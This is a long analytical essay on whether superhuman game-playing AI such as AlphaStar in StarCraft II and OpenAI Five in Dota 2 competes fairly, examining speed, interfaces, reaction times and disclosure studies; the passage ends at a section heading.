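A low fairness rating did not always mean low trust. Among the human players, novices who knew about the agent's abilities gave it the lowest fairness rating in the table and the highest trust rating. They may have thought the match was unequal but still wanted to learn from the opponent.

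The paper's summary also says that disclosure caused frustration, but Chua and colleagues give no frustration score. The summary links novices' frustration and defeatism to "cooperative scenarios", but the cooperative part of the research used a chatbot and only simulated users. The paper also describes experts who stopped trying to win once they knew about the agent and only tried to prolong the game. It doesn't say how many did this or make clear whether they were people.

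*Superhuman AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) changed its account of novices between versions. The first version tested only simulated players. Its summary reported that simulated novices who were told the agent was superhuman found it fairer and less toxic, because they attributed their defeat to skill instead of hidden cheating. The second version's summary left out this result and instead reported frustration, defeatism and overreliance. The simulated novices' StarCraft II scores were the same in both versions.

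The simulated results are a poor substitute for the human ones. Gemini responded to a prompt that described a game and spelled out a character's biases, so its ratings may largely reflect the prompt's wording. The main table of simulated results also includes a half-point increase in toxicity that the researchers *expected* from the chatbot experiment. They added it to an expert score that was already at the maximum of 5.

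The human sample is too small to support more than very limited conclusions by itself. Three skill levels and three conditions make nine groups, averaging fewer than four people each. In a group of four, one person who answers 1 instead of 5 lowers the average by a point, which is more than the difference in fairness ratings between the two groups of experts. Fairness ratings fell at all three skill levels, but if disclosure had no effect, all three would still move in the same direction by chance about a quarter of the time. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that disclosure makes an agent seem fair, but it can't show how large the effect is or whether beginners and experts differ.

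Its results also partly conflict with the idea that superhuman play in itself looks like cheating. Experts rated the human-level opponent 2.33 for fairness on average, well below the 3.75 they gave the superhuman agent when they did not know what it was. Participants often mentioned "inhuman speed" as a reason to suspect unfairness, so some did take superhuman play for cheating, but the ratings don't show that most players do so without prompting.

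The reception of AI opponents in one commercial game suggests that players don't object to programs as such. The shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds began adding AI opponents to some matches in 2020, and players knew that some were present. According to the University of Florida (2026), the developers tuned these opponents to be slightly worse than the average person, which helped new players practise and gain confidence. In interviews for *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, the study behind the university's report, players said they had expected dull matches but found many of the AI players surprisingly clever. Because these agents were not obviously better than people, their reception is weak evidence of how players would treat a superhuman one.

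Trust in a machine can also depend on things unrelated to how it plays. In *Robots Playing Fair?*, Biswas and Murray compared how 71 people responded to playing rock-paper-scissors with Pepper, a robot with a body, and with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The participants trusted Pepper significantly more.

### Where appearance and advantage come apart

Play that looks like cheating may involve no unfair advantage. Some of the players whom BotPrize judges tagged as bots were people, with only human eyes and hands. An agent that is faster than any person may also be playing fairly if the organisers wanted to find the strongest player of any kind, and observers cannot learn that purpose from watching the agent play.

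Players can also mistake cheating for fair play, and this error is harder to notice. Reviewers of Kohan 2 did not notice that its AI used hidden information about enemy strength, because it attacked sensibly and at an ordinary pace. In *User perceptions of player substitution with Deep Player Behavior Models*, Smeddinck studied an online action game in which programs closely modelled on individual players replaced them when they lost their connection. The other players could not tell the programs from the people they had replaced. Such a program could receive the positions of hidden enemies and still seem ordinary, as long as it did not act on that information too often.

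Players of real-money games have reason to worry about this. NYU JIPEL's *Angry Gamers Developer Caught Using Bots in Disguise of Humans* reports that customers of the mobile game company AviaGames brought a class action in 2023 accusing it of fraud. They alleged that the company had used "unbeatable" bots against them. A company that used bots could make them react slowly and sometimes lose, which would leave customers with little evidence that they had played against bots.

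Suppose a StarCraft II player hides an army in one of four places, and an agent that can see through the fog waits a second, sends a scout to the right place and then attacks. To the player, the agent seems to have found the army by scouting. An honest opponent who guessed would also scout the right place first one time in four, so a single game gives the player almost no reason to suspect cheating. An honest opponent would guess right three times in a row only one time in 64, but to notice such a streak, the player would have to meet the same opponent three times and keep count.

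## AlphaStar in StarCraft II: the dispute over speed and the game it lost

Before AlphaStar played anonymously online, it played two professionals in private. It won five games in a row against Dario Wünsch (TLO) on 12 December 2018, and five in a row against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) a week later. DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019. MaNa then played a modified version of AlphaStar and won. Later that year, a more restricted version reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) traced this history for the research group AI Impacts and tried to work out whether AlphaStar had won through speed.

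### The December games

StarCraft II has three races, each with its own units, and professionals usually specialise in one. TLO normally plays Zerg, but he played these games as Protoss because AlphaStar could play only that race. MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, placed him among the ten strongest Protoss players. His defeat was therefore better evidence of AlphaStar's strength than TLO's was.

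DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate recorded human games. It then had many versions play one another in a league for 14 days, giving a single agent up to 200 years of playing experience. According to Korzekwa, the two professionals faced 11 different agents over their 11 games. A player who noticed a weakness in one game could not count on finding it in the next, so the ten wins are weak evidence of whether a player could exploit any one of these agents.

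AlphaStar played without a screen, mouse or keyboard. The game's software sent it a list of units and buildings, including each one's location and health. AlphaStar sent back commands that named the units and the coordinates of their target, so it could not misclick. It could not see through the fog of war, but it saw the whole visible map at once. A person sees only the part shown on the screen, called the *camera*, and has to move it to see the rest.

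DeepMind argued that AlphaStar divided its attention much as people do, because it switched between places on the map about 30 times a minute, like TLO and MaNa. But that figure only measures how often the agent changed where it acted. When AlphaStar switched to a battle, it could still see the other side of the map, which a human player can't do.

Direct commands also made the game easier to learn. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, compared two ways of giving orders in a small economy-building exercise. With human-like controls, the agent had to move the camera, select a unit by its position on the screen and then place a building. Each of these three steps had about 330,000 options, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ combinations in total. With direct commands, the agent chose one of 4 actions, one of 64 units and one of 65,536 locations, or about 17 million combinations. The agent with direct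 commands learned the exercise, while the one with human-like controls hardly improved. Slowing an agent down during a match doesn't remove this advantage in training.

### Why average APM misled

DeepMind's announcement gave AlphaStar's average as 277 actions per minute (APM), against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Korzekwa found lower rates but a similar gap in the second game of AlphaStar's series against MaNa, with AlphaStar averaging 180 APM and MaNa 270. Their highest rates over five seconds were 495 and 615 APM, so AlphaStar was slower by both measures.

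The commands behind the two peaks were very different. MaNa reached 615 early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving either a new order. Professionals often do this, perhaps to warm up their fingers. AlphaStar reached 495 in the battle that probably won it the game. It kept its units together and away from dangerous spots, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies and used a special ability to lift others off the ground. It also gave its base a few orders during the battle.

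Players therefore distinguish raw APM from *effective APM* (EPM), which excludes redundant commands. Korzekwa, who describes himself as not very good at the game, added needless clicks and key presses during a match against the built-in opponent. He averaged 130 APM, up from 50 in an earlier match, and played about as well as before.

TLO's figure of 678 actions per minute was even less informative, because he used rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command many times. DeepMind explained this five days after the broadcast and conceded in the same note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's.

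Averages also don't show when a player acts. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar to 600 APM over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allowed 50 actions, and the agent could use most of them within a single second. If it spent 55 seconds at 150 APM and five seconds at the maximum, its average for the minute would be only about 188 APM, though those five seconds might have decided the game.

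### Korzekwa's comparison of speed in combat

Korzekwa tried to measure how fast people act when it matters most. He asked StarCraft players online to name exceptionally fast professionals, then analysed 15 tournament replays that included them. In each replay, he took each player's three highest five-second peaks in speed and noted whether the player was mainly fighting at the time. He also measured two to four other five-second stretches of combat. He then measured AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa in a similar way.

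| Rate over five seconds | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals' usual peaks outside combat | 550–600 |
| Professionals' usual peaks in combat | 200–350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 |
| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | Just under 500 |

Some professionals went above 350 APM in combat, but their fastest stretches usually included redundant clicks or orders to their bases. Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone had passed 400 to 450 APM with combat commands alone. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 in six of those. 500 APM is about 42 commands in five seconds, compared with 29 at 350 APM.

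The kind of command matters as well. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, then one of the best players in the world, reached 600 actions per minute. About a third of those roughly 100 actions came from holding down a key to produce new units. AlphaStar's fast commands in combat needed precise timing and separate targets.

The method has several weaknesses, most of which Korzekwa points out. He is not an expert player, yet he judged by eye which stretches counted as combat. His software seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which is a serious error when measuring five-second windows, and it left out some kinds of action. The choice of players also depended on a few people's recommendations. But deliberately picking fast players and including some of their orders to their bases should have made the human figures too high, and so made the gap look smaller than it was.

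Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the series and was probably why it won. His measurements support the first conclusion better than the second. A replay shows how fast the agent acted, but not whether it would have lost if it had been slower. Only a handicap test, in which MaNa played the same agents under a lower speed limit, could show that.

### The game MaNa won

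For the live game in January, DeepMind used an agent that had trained for seven days and had to control a camera. It still received lists instead of an image, but they covered only about one screen of the map at a time, and it had to use actions to look elsewhere.

MaNa loaded two Immortals, powerful ground units, into a flying transport and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base. When AlphaStar's army came back to defend, he picked them up and flew away. He did this repeatedly, and AlphaStar turned its whole army around each time, while MaNa built up an army strong enough to win. AlphaStar could have left a few units at home or built an aircraft able to shoot down the transport. Liu adds that MaNa also used an invisible scout to watch what AlphaStar was doing.

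AlphaStar's loss looks like a reasoning failure. Its reactions showed that it had detected the transport, and it had enough time to change its plan. The camera may have made it harder to control two groups of units in different places, but building one aircraft to attack the transport would have taken little extra attention.

It is less clear why this agent made the mistake. Korzekwa suggests that it may have struggled to control the camera, that it may have needed more training, or that AlphaStar may always have had obvious weaknesses that MaNa had only now learned to exploit. The camera control, the training and MaNa's knowledge of AlphaStar had all changed since December.

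| | December games against MaNa | January game |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's view | Whole visible map | About one screen |
| Training | About 14 days | 7 days |
| MaNa's previous games against AlphaStar | 0 to 4 | 5 |
| Result | 5 wins for AlphaStar | 1 win for MaNa |

As evidence for the camera explanation, Korzekwa notes that the January agent seemed to handle events on opposite sides of the map less well and to split its army less readily. It also had to remember what was happening elsewhere instead of seeing it constantly.

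The argument about training compares the January agent with the agents that beat TLO, which had trained for about as long. Those agents lost 94% of their league games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But a week of training may have helped the January agent more, because DeepMind trained it against the existing league, which gave it strong opponents from the start. In DeepMind's internal ratings, it was almost as strong as an agent that saw the whole map. However, those ratings came from games between agents and may be a poor measure of how an agent copes with a tactic that only a human has tried.

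Korzekwa thought the camera and the shorter training were the main causes, but found it hard to rule out that the December agents already had the same weakness. They may never have faced this tactic in training, and MaNa didn't use it against them. If he had, they might also have marched back and forth. The causes could also have worked together, with the camera making a minor weakness serious enough to lose the game.

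To separate the effects of the camera and the training time, DeepMind could have trained agents with and without the camera, each for one week and for two, and asked MaNa to try the same drops several times against all four. A single game can't rule out luck. Someone who initially considered every win rate equally likely would still give AlphaStar a one-in-seven chance of losing its next game after five straight wins. DeepMind's researchers also said it was hard to tell whether the camera, the training or something else had caused the weakness.

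### The restricted version on the public servers

In July 2019, DeepMind and the game's developer, Blizzard, announced that AlphaStar would play on the European servers against people who had agreed to take part. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version, which could play all three races and trained for 44 days. The paper acknowledges that fairness in a real-time match between a person and a computer has no generally accepted definition. Vinyals and colleagues set AlphaStar's limits in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees.

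AlphaStar had to move a virtual camera. For visible enemy units outside the camera's view, it received only their owner, their position and a general description of how they were displayed. It could still select its own units anywhere on the map. People can do this only by assigning groups of units to keys, which is less flexible. Liu calls this setup a "fake camera". AlphaStar also received facts that a person has to work out or remember, such as how long an enemy unit must wait before it can attack again, which is a mild form of privileged information.

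AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, less than half the 50 allowed in December. But one of these actions could select units, choose an ability and pick a target, which the game could count as three actions, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an announcement published in October with the paper. The cap therefore allowed up to 66 counted actions in five seconds, or 792 actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar stayed well below that in most games, partly because camera movements used up its allowance without adding to its APM.

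AlphaStar took about 110 ms to act on an observation, because of computing time and the network connection. It also decided in advance when to look at the game next, on average 370 ms later. If it had looked exactly every 370 ms, it would have responded to an unexpected event after 110 to 480 ms, or 295 ms on average. The intervals varied, so its actual average was probably longer. Still, its fastest responses took about half as long as the 231 ms that Woods and colleagues measured for people clicking in response to a single expected signal.

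The games were anonymous, and AlphaStar had no access to its opponents' identities. The final version played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Its ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 respectively, which placed it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

This was an exceptional result, but it didn't put AlphaStar above the best professionals. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on TLO's recent matches, which gave him a rating of 6,334. By their formula, TLO would have had about a 54% chance of beating the Protoss agent and about an 81% chance of beating the Zerg agent. He had lost 5–0 in December, but that agent had looser limits and he was not playing his usual race.

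### Raw and effective actions on the public servers

The figures Vinyals and colleagues report for the public games show how much the choice of measure matters. They include averages for both AlphaStar and the human players.

| Race | AlphaStar, raw APM | Humans, raw APM | AlphaStar, effective APM | Humans, effective APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 183 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 187 | 165 |
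| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 211 | 205 |

AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute (APM) than humans with every race, but its rate of effective actions was slightly higher. Between 81% and 92% of its actions were effective, compared with 65% to 71% of the humans'. At one point in a replay Liu cites, the human was acting at 461 APM and AlphaStar at 221, but only 48 of the human's actions per minute were effective, compared with all 221 of AlphaStar's.

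Vinyals and colleagues emphasise that AlphaStar's peaks were much lower than human peaks, even in effective actions. As Protoss, its highest effective rate was 587 APM, against 1,814 for the humans. But effective actions include useful orders outside combat, many of which are easy to repeat. The fastest human Zerg player reached 4,166 effective APM, about 69 actions a second, which is plausible only if the player was holding down a key. A fair comparison of peaks would have to separate combat from other play, as Korzekwa did for the earlier games.

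Korzekwa also looked at replays posted by people who believed they had played the restricted agent. In those replays, its rate peaked at 380 APM, outside combat. The sample was informal and he couldn't be certain that every opponent was AlphaStar, but it suggests that the new cap had removed most of the extreme bursts.

Liu argues that people were still at a disadvantage because they spent a larger share of their actions moving the camera. He estimates that in the games AlphaStar played as Protoss, it made 124 effective actions a minute, excluding camera movements, and its opponents made 78, a difference of 58%. This estimate is doubtful because, according to DeepMind, the game doesn't count camera movements towards APM, so Liu may have subtracted them twice. Without that adjustment, his figures are 182 and 154, a difference of 18%.

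His point about precision is stronger. In one game, fast-moving enemy Zerglings attacked AlphaStar's workers. Most people would have retreated, because the units overlapped and were hard to select individually. AlphaStar fought back with its workers, moved the injured ones out of danger and lost none. It could take the riskier option because it could select exactly the right unit every time. But Vinyals and colleagues note that it chose locations on a coarse grid, which made it less accurate than a person when targeting a spot within the camera's view.

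### Weaknesses that remained

Liu studied 90 replays of the final version and found several mistakes that more speed would not have fixed. In one game, the opponent defended with Lurkers, which attack while invisible. For several minutes, AlphaStar's army kept advancing, taking damage and retreating. AlphaStar never built a detector to reveal the Lurkers, although it could have at any time. In another game, it kept ordering melee units to attack a cannon surrounded by enemy workers, but the units needed to kill a worker first to reach the cannon.

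AlphaStar had learned to defend against the common tactic of secretly building cannons near an opponent's base. But when one player changed the layout slightly by placing a cannon in a narrow space between two other buildings, AlphaStar's workers split up and failed to destroy the cannon, and AlphaStar lost the game. Liu also found that AlphaStar used nearly the same opening plan in 93% of its games as Zerg and rarely switched plans when one failed.

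Liu attributes these mistakes to AlphaStar's inability to reason from the rules of the game. The replays show only that it responded badly to certain situations and kept doing so within the same game. It may have faced too few Lurkers in training to learn how to counter them. If so, more varied training might fix the mistakes without giving the agent any general ability to reason.

DeepMind had tried to provide that variety by including *exploiter* agents in the league. These were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, so that the main agents would learn to defend themselves. In a smaller experiment, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Even after the agents had trained for 44 days, people still found tactics that the exploiters had missed. This makes it somewhat less likely that MaNa won in January only because his opponent had trained for a week.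 But the final version came from a different league and used a camera, so the evidence is not conclusive.

The public games were also a poor test of whether AlphaStar could be exploited. Opponents usually didn't know they were facing it and had little chance to repeat a tactic against it. Some worked it out afterwards. Lowko, who broadcasts his games, beat an opponent that behaved oddly, then saw in the replay that it had never assigned units to keys, which almost every player at that level does. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games because players had identified the agent. Vinyals and colleagues say that their results do not directly measure how easily AlphaStar could be exploited under repeated play.

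### Testing different action limits

Vinyals and colleagues also ran a handicap test, which was missing from the December series, though only against other agents. They trained Protoss agents on one map under different action limits and rated them on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" opponent scores 603.

| Limit, as a share of AlphaStar's | Actions allowed in five seconds | Rating |
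|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | – | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference. Even the agent limited to about two actions every five seconds was rated far above the built-in opponent, so much of its strength must have come from choosing useful actions. This is some of the best evidence that AlphaStar learned to make good decisions as well as fast ones.

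More surprisingly, agents with looser limits did worse. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent more of their training perfecting the control of individual units and less on learning different strategies, but they did not test this explanation separately. It fits the earlier invented example, in which a fast agent had less to gain from choosing better plans.

The camera mattered more. An agent trained only to imitate people beat the built-in opponent in 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one, so the share of games it failed to win roughly tripled. This doesn't show how much the camera weakened the agent that played MaNa, which had trained further, but it makes it plausible that the camera helped him win.

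None of these tests shows how a slower AlphaStar would have done against MaNa. Agents and people have different weaknesses, and a burst of rapid actions that gains little against another program may decide the game against a person who cannot respond in time.

### DeepMind's defence and the critics' case

In January 2019, DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions, in overall strategy and in battle, rather than through its click rate, reaction times or direct interface. It cited the agent's low average number of actions per minute, its average reaction delay of 350 ms and the high internal rating of the version with a camera.

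A better argument for its view is that speed alone had not been enough to beat professionals. According to Vinyals and colleagues, earlier StarCraft programs had performed tens of thousands of actions a minute or watched the whole map at once, and none had beaten one. In the public games, the version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate people rated above 84% of players, and further training raised that to 99.8%. Both versions used the same interface under the final restrictions, so the improvement must have come from what the agent learned, which included better control of units as well as better strategy.

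Scientific American reported that critics objected to the December matches as unfair because of AlphaStar's speed and precision. In one game against MaNa, AlphaStar attacked from three directions with Stalkers, which can teleport short distances, and beat an army of Immortals, which normally defeat Stalkers easily. AlphaStar's choice of army made sense only because it could control every group at once. MaNa later said that unit control was AlphaStar's greatest strength and that it had won because of its mechanics.

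Unfamiliar tactics may also have helped AlphaStar. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz said that it sometimes did things the professionals had not seen before, such as building more units of one kind than usual. She thought it was unclear whether AlphaStar had out-thought the professionals or only surprised them. MaNa had little opportunity to adapt because he played five games against five different agents.

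Another critic, Pietikäinen, whose analysis Boing Boing quoted, suspected that DeepMind had been unable to impose a stricter limit because AlphaStar had learned needless clicking from human replays, and a low cap would have left it too few actions for anything useful. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the agents had picked up this habit. But in the later tests, halving the usual limit barely affected performance, which suggests that a strict cap does not make learning impossible.

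DeepMind could show that AlphaStar made far better decisions than earlier programs, and the critics could still be right to doubt that it would have beaten MaNa at human speed. DeepMind's statement that speed did not explain the wins is hard to accept given Korzekwa's measurements and the Stalker battle. The Grandmaster result is much better evidence of good judgement, because AlphaStar achieved it with fewer actions and a camera view, though it kept its precise control. TLO said that this version felt fair and no longer superhuman. He was well informed but not independent, since he had advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper.

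AlphaStar's speed advantage came partly from deciding quickly, which many players would count as part of skill rather than mere execution. Professionals can press keys at 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually manage 200 to 350 in a fight, evidently because they also have to decide what to do and aim the mouse. Slowing the game for both players would give the human more time to think and aim, which would help to isolate the quality of their decisions, whereas a cap on the agent's actions leaves its thinking as fast as before.

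### Later StarCraft agents

Other groups soon built on AlphaStar's methods. Liu reports that an agent called SCC beat professional players in June 2020, but it used the direct interface and averaged 250 to 400 APM. Liu infers from videos of its games that it had no camera restriction. SCC therefore played under conditions closer to those of December 2018 than to those of the Grandmaster test. Another agent, TStarBot-X, had open code, but it relied partly on hand-written rules and was weaker than SCC.

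Neither agent met the challenge that DeepMind and Blizzard had set in 2017, when they released a research version of StarCraft II in which an agent would read the screen and click on units to select them. Liu proposes going further and making agents worse than people at the mechanical side of the game, with a limit of 120 effective actions a minute, a real camera and an error in 15% of commands. To win under those conditions, an agent would have to rely much more on its choice of strategy. In a 2026 contest for StarCraft bots, the problem was rule-breaking, not speed.

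## OpenAI Five in Dota 2: data feeds and fast coordination

While DeepMind was training AlphaStar, OpenAI was building agents for Dota 2, another real-time game with fog of war. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one *hero*, a character with its own abilities, and earns gold to buy items that strengthen it. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march towards the enemy base, and a team wins by destroying the main building there. Players direct far fewer units than in StarCraft II, so critics worried less about actions per minute than about what the agents could see, how quickly they reacted and how well the five on a team coordinated.

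### From one hero to five

OpenAI began with a bot for one-on-one games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how the bot went from losing to ordinary players to beating top professionals in about two months, mostly by playing against itself. In August 2017, the bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 at The International, the game's biggest tournament. Both sides used Shadow Fiend, a hero whose attacks depend on exact timing and placement. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* objected that bots naturally excel at such precision, and that this one could get the distance between the heroes as data.

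People still beat the bot by playing in ways it had not encountered in training. The professional player Pajkatt won a game by buying a healing item unusually early and then baiting the bot into a fight. OpenAI added the item to the bot's training. Visitors to The International then played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found several exploits. In one, called *creep pulling*, the player lured the bot's creeps into a chase around the map until the bot lost a tower. In another, the player bought items that made their hero faster than the bot's from the start.

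The five-player version, OpenAI Five, appeared in June 2018. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists its main matches.

| Date | Opponents | Games won and lost by OpenAI Five | Length of wins (minutes) | Length of losses (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17 | 39, 49 |
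| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 | – | 46, 52 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 32, 48, 49 | – |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24 to 28 | – |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17, 28, 32 | – |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 21, 38 | – |

In August 2018 the agents' wins were quick and their losses were drawn out. Berner and colleagues explain that early in training the agents favoured large group fights over gathering resources for later. The agents often won within 20 minutes this way, but if their opponents avoided early fights, the agents fell behind and could not recover. Fast reactions did not make up for this faulty plan. By October the agents could also win games that lasted nearly 50 minutes.

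OpenAI Five was the first AI system to beat the reigning world champions of an esport, OG, who had won The International in 2018. Irpan (2019) notes that one ranking placed OG only 11th at the time, but thinks this hardly matters, because an agent that can beat semi-professionals usually needs only more training to beat the best. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose heroes to exploit the agents' supposed weakness against early ambushes and still lost.

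### What the agents received and how they acted

OpenAI Five played using about 16,000 values that the game's software sent it every fourth frame, rather than the screen image. These values included the exact position, health, attack damage and movement speed of up to 189 units, and whether each hero was using an ability.

The human and AI teams had access to the same information, but not at the same time (The Register, 2018). A person has to click on a unit to see its exact figures. If each of the ten heroes took half a second, checking them all would take five seconds, and the agents would receive about 37 complete updates in that time.

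Most of this was not privileged information, because the fog hid the same units from both sides. But the paper's record of changes lists the removal of some "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018. It doesn't describe these observations, so it is unclear whether they had helped the agents in earlier games. The defeats at The International and the win over OG came after the change.

The data also left out some things that people could see. When OpenAI (2018) introduced the team in June, it explained that until recently the agents had not received the location of *Shrapnel*, an ability that rains projectiles on an area. They learned to walk out of the area when their health began to fall, but not to avoid walking in. Missing information caused this mistake, though it looked like bad judgement.

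To act, an agent chose an action, such as an ability, and then a target from a list of visible units. For some actions it also chose an *offset*, a point on a nine-by-nine grid around the target or its own hero. A person has to press a key and move the cursor onto a target that may be moving. The agent could choose the wrong target, but it could not accidentally click next to the right one.

A separate copy of one neural network controlled each hero. The copies received nearly identical data at the same time, and in the final version they pooled part of what they had extracted from it. Human teammates, by contrast, have to tell one another what they have noticed and what they intend to do.

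OpenAI's programmers wrote rules by hand for buying items, improving abilities and running the courier that delivered items. Some of the agents' apparent good judgement therefore came from the programmers rather than the networks.

### What a delay of 217 milliseconds left out

The first version of OpenAI Five reacted in 80 ms on average, which OpenAI acknowledged was faster than people. By August 2018 its reaction time was about 200 ms, and Berner and colleagues report an average of 217 ms for the final version.

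They derive this figure from the game's frame rate. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so one frame lasts 1,000 ÷ 30 = 33.3 ms. The agent received frames in batches of four, and a surprising event could occur at any point in a batch, so the agent had to wait between one and four frames to observe it. It then took another four frames to respond. The total was between five and eight frames:

- Shortest delay: 5 × 33.3 = 167 ms
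- Longest delay: 8 × 33.3 = 267 ms
- Average delay: 6.5 × 33.3 = 217 ms

Berner and colleagues compare this with a human reaction time of 250 ms in controlled experiments, and concede that people probably take longer during a game. The agent's delay, unlike a person's, also did not depend on what was happening in the game.

Even with equal reaction delays, the agent would have an advantage. A reaction delay covers only the time until the first response, which for a person may be the start of a mouse movement but for the agent was a complete order with the right target.

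Suppose an enemy starts casting a spell that takes 400 ms, and a hero within range can interrupt it instantly. The agent's order arrives after 267 ms at the latest, so the agent can stop the spell every time. A person who also reacts in 217 ms, but then needs 250 ms to move the cursor and click, acts after 467 ms and can stop the spell only by anticipating it.

Small differences in reliability also compound when heroes combine their abilities. Suppose a combined attack works only if all five heroes act correctly and on time. If each human player does their part 90% of the time, the attack works 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. If each agent does its part 99% of the time, the attack works about 95% of the time. The agents would win more of these fights even if both teams chose equally good moments to attack.

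Exact data can also make an agent appear to have better judgement. Berner and colleagues report that people tend to be cautious when their hero is low on health, while OpenAI Five seemed to judge precisely when an attack was worth the risk. It had learned to weigh such risks, but it also knew the exact health and attack damage of every visible unit nearby. Its behaviour alone doesn't show how well it would have judged them if it had to estimate these figures from the screen.

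### The charge of cheating and OpenAI's reply

In August 2018, Matthew Gault of the technology site Motherboard argued that OpenAI's agents were "basically cheating". Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating* quotes his view that they won because of restrictions on the game and "an inhuman advantage". Canaan and colleagues recount his point that tournaments had disqualified people for using mice programmed to carry out several commands at once. OpenAI Five, by comparison, played "like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". Gault wanted the agents to learn from the images that human players see.

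The comparison with programmable mice is good because such a mouse also removes physical steps between a decision and its result. However, a tournament bans the mouse because its rules require everyone to use ordinary equipment, and OpenAI's opponents had agreed to play against a program with a different interface. The agents had an advantage in execution, but they didn't break the rules by using it.

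Mike Cook, an AI researcher, was more favourable. Canaan and colleagues report that he viewed the project positively overall but noticed the agents interrupting spells and coordinating powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, despite the 200 ms delay. He also warned that the agents' excellent play in group fights could make them seem better at the rest of the game than they were, and that creep pulling or unusual hero combinations might confuse them. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Clickuorice Allsorts*, Cook suggested rethinking the whole idea of people playing against computers.

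OpenAI said it chose this interface because it wanted to study planning and high-level decisions rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power it needed. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the agents saw everything at once, but don't believe this significantly biased the comparison with people.

Both reasons justify the interface as a research choice, but neither shows that the agents would have beaten OG without it. Berner and colleagues could have tested this by handicapping the agents, for example by giving them exact figures for only one unit at a time or by making some of their orders miss. They ran experiments on many aspects of training, but not on this.

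The agents' record is better evidence that the interface alone was not enough. They already had structured data, direct commands and a delay of about 200 ms when they lost both games at The International. OpenAI (2019) attributes the later improvement to eight times as much training computation, and reports that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the one from The International. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the older version had trained on an earlier edition of Dota 2. Still, the agents must have improved mainly through what they learned, which may have included how to make better use of exact data and fast coordination.

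### Seventeen heroes instead of 117

Gault also complained about the restrictions. In June 2018, both teams had to use the same five heroes, and the game left out central features of professional play, including *wards*, which let a team see part of the map, and Roshan, a powerful monster that teams fight for a valuable reward. OpenAI removed most of the restrictions before The International.

Two restrictions remained for the match against OG. Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and they could not use items that let one player control several units at once. OpenAI excluded these items to avoid the technical work of supporting them.

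With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five. With 117, there are about 22 quadrillion, or 4.6 billion times as many. An agent does not have to learn each combination separately, but every new hero brings abilities that interact with those of all the others. The limit of 17 heroes also kept human players from using much of what they knew. OG's players had spent their careers on the full game, while the agents had played the equivalent of 45,000 years, mostly in versions with few heroes.

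The small pool also helped the agents choose their heroes. OpenAI had trained the network to predict its chance of winning. There were so few possible line-ups that a program could calculate this chance for all of them in advance and look for the best choice at each turn. In the first game against OG, the predicted chance rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice.

An earlier match showed how much the choice of heroes mattered. On 5 August 2018, after the agents had won two games, the audience picked a deliberately bad line-up for them in the third. OpenAI (2018) reports that the agents estimated their chance of winning at 2.9% before it began, and they lost. They had the same interface as in the first two games, so at least in that game, their execution could not make up for a poor line-up.

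It is unclear how well OpenAI Five would have played with all 117 heroes. In a test of early training, learning with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But when OpenAI later tried to train the system to professional level with up to 25 heroes, it reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was improving too slowly to be ready to play OG. OpenAI thought more training or a larger network might solve the problem, but had not found the cause.

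### The public trial and the team that won ten games

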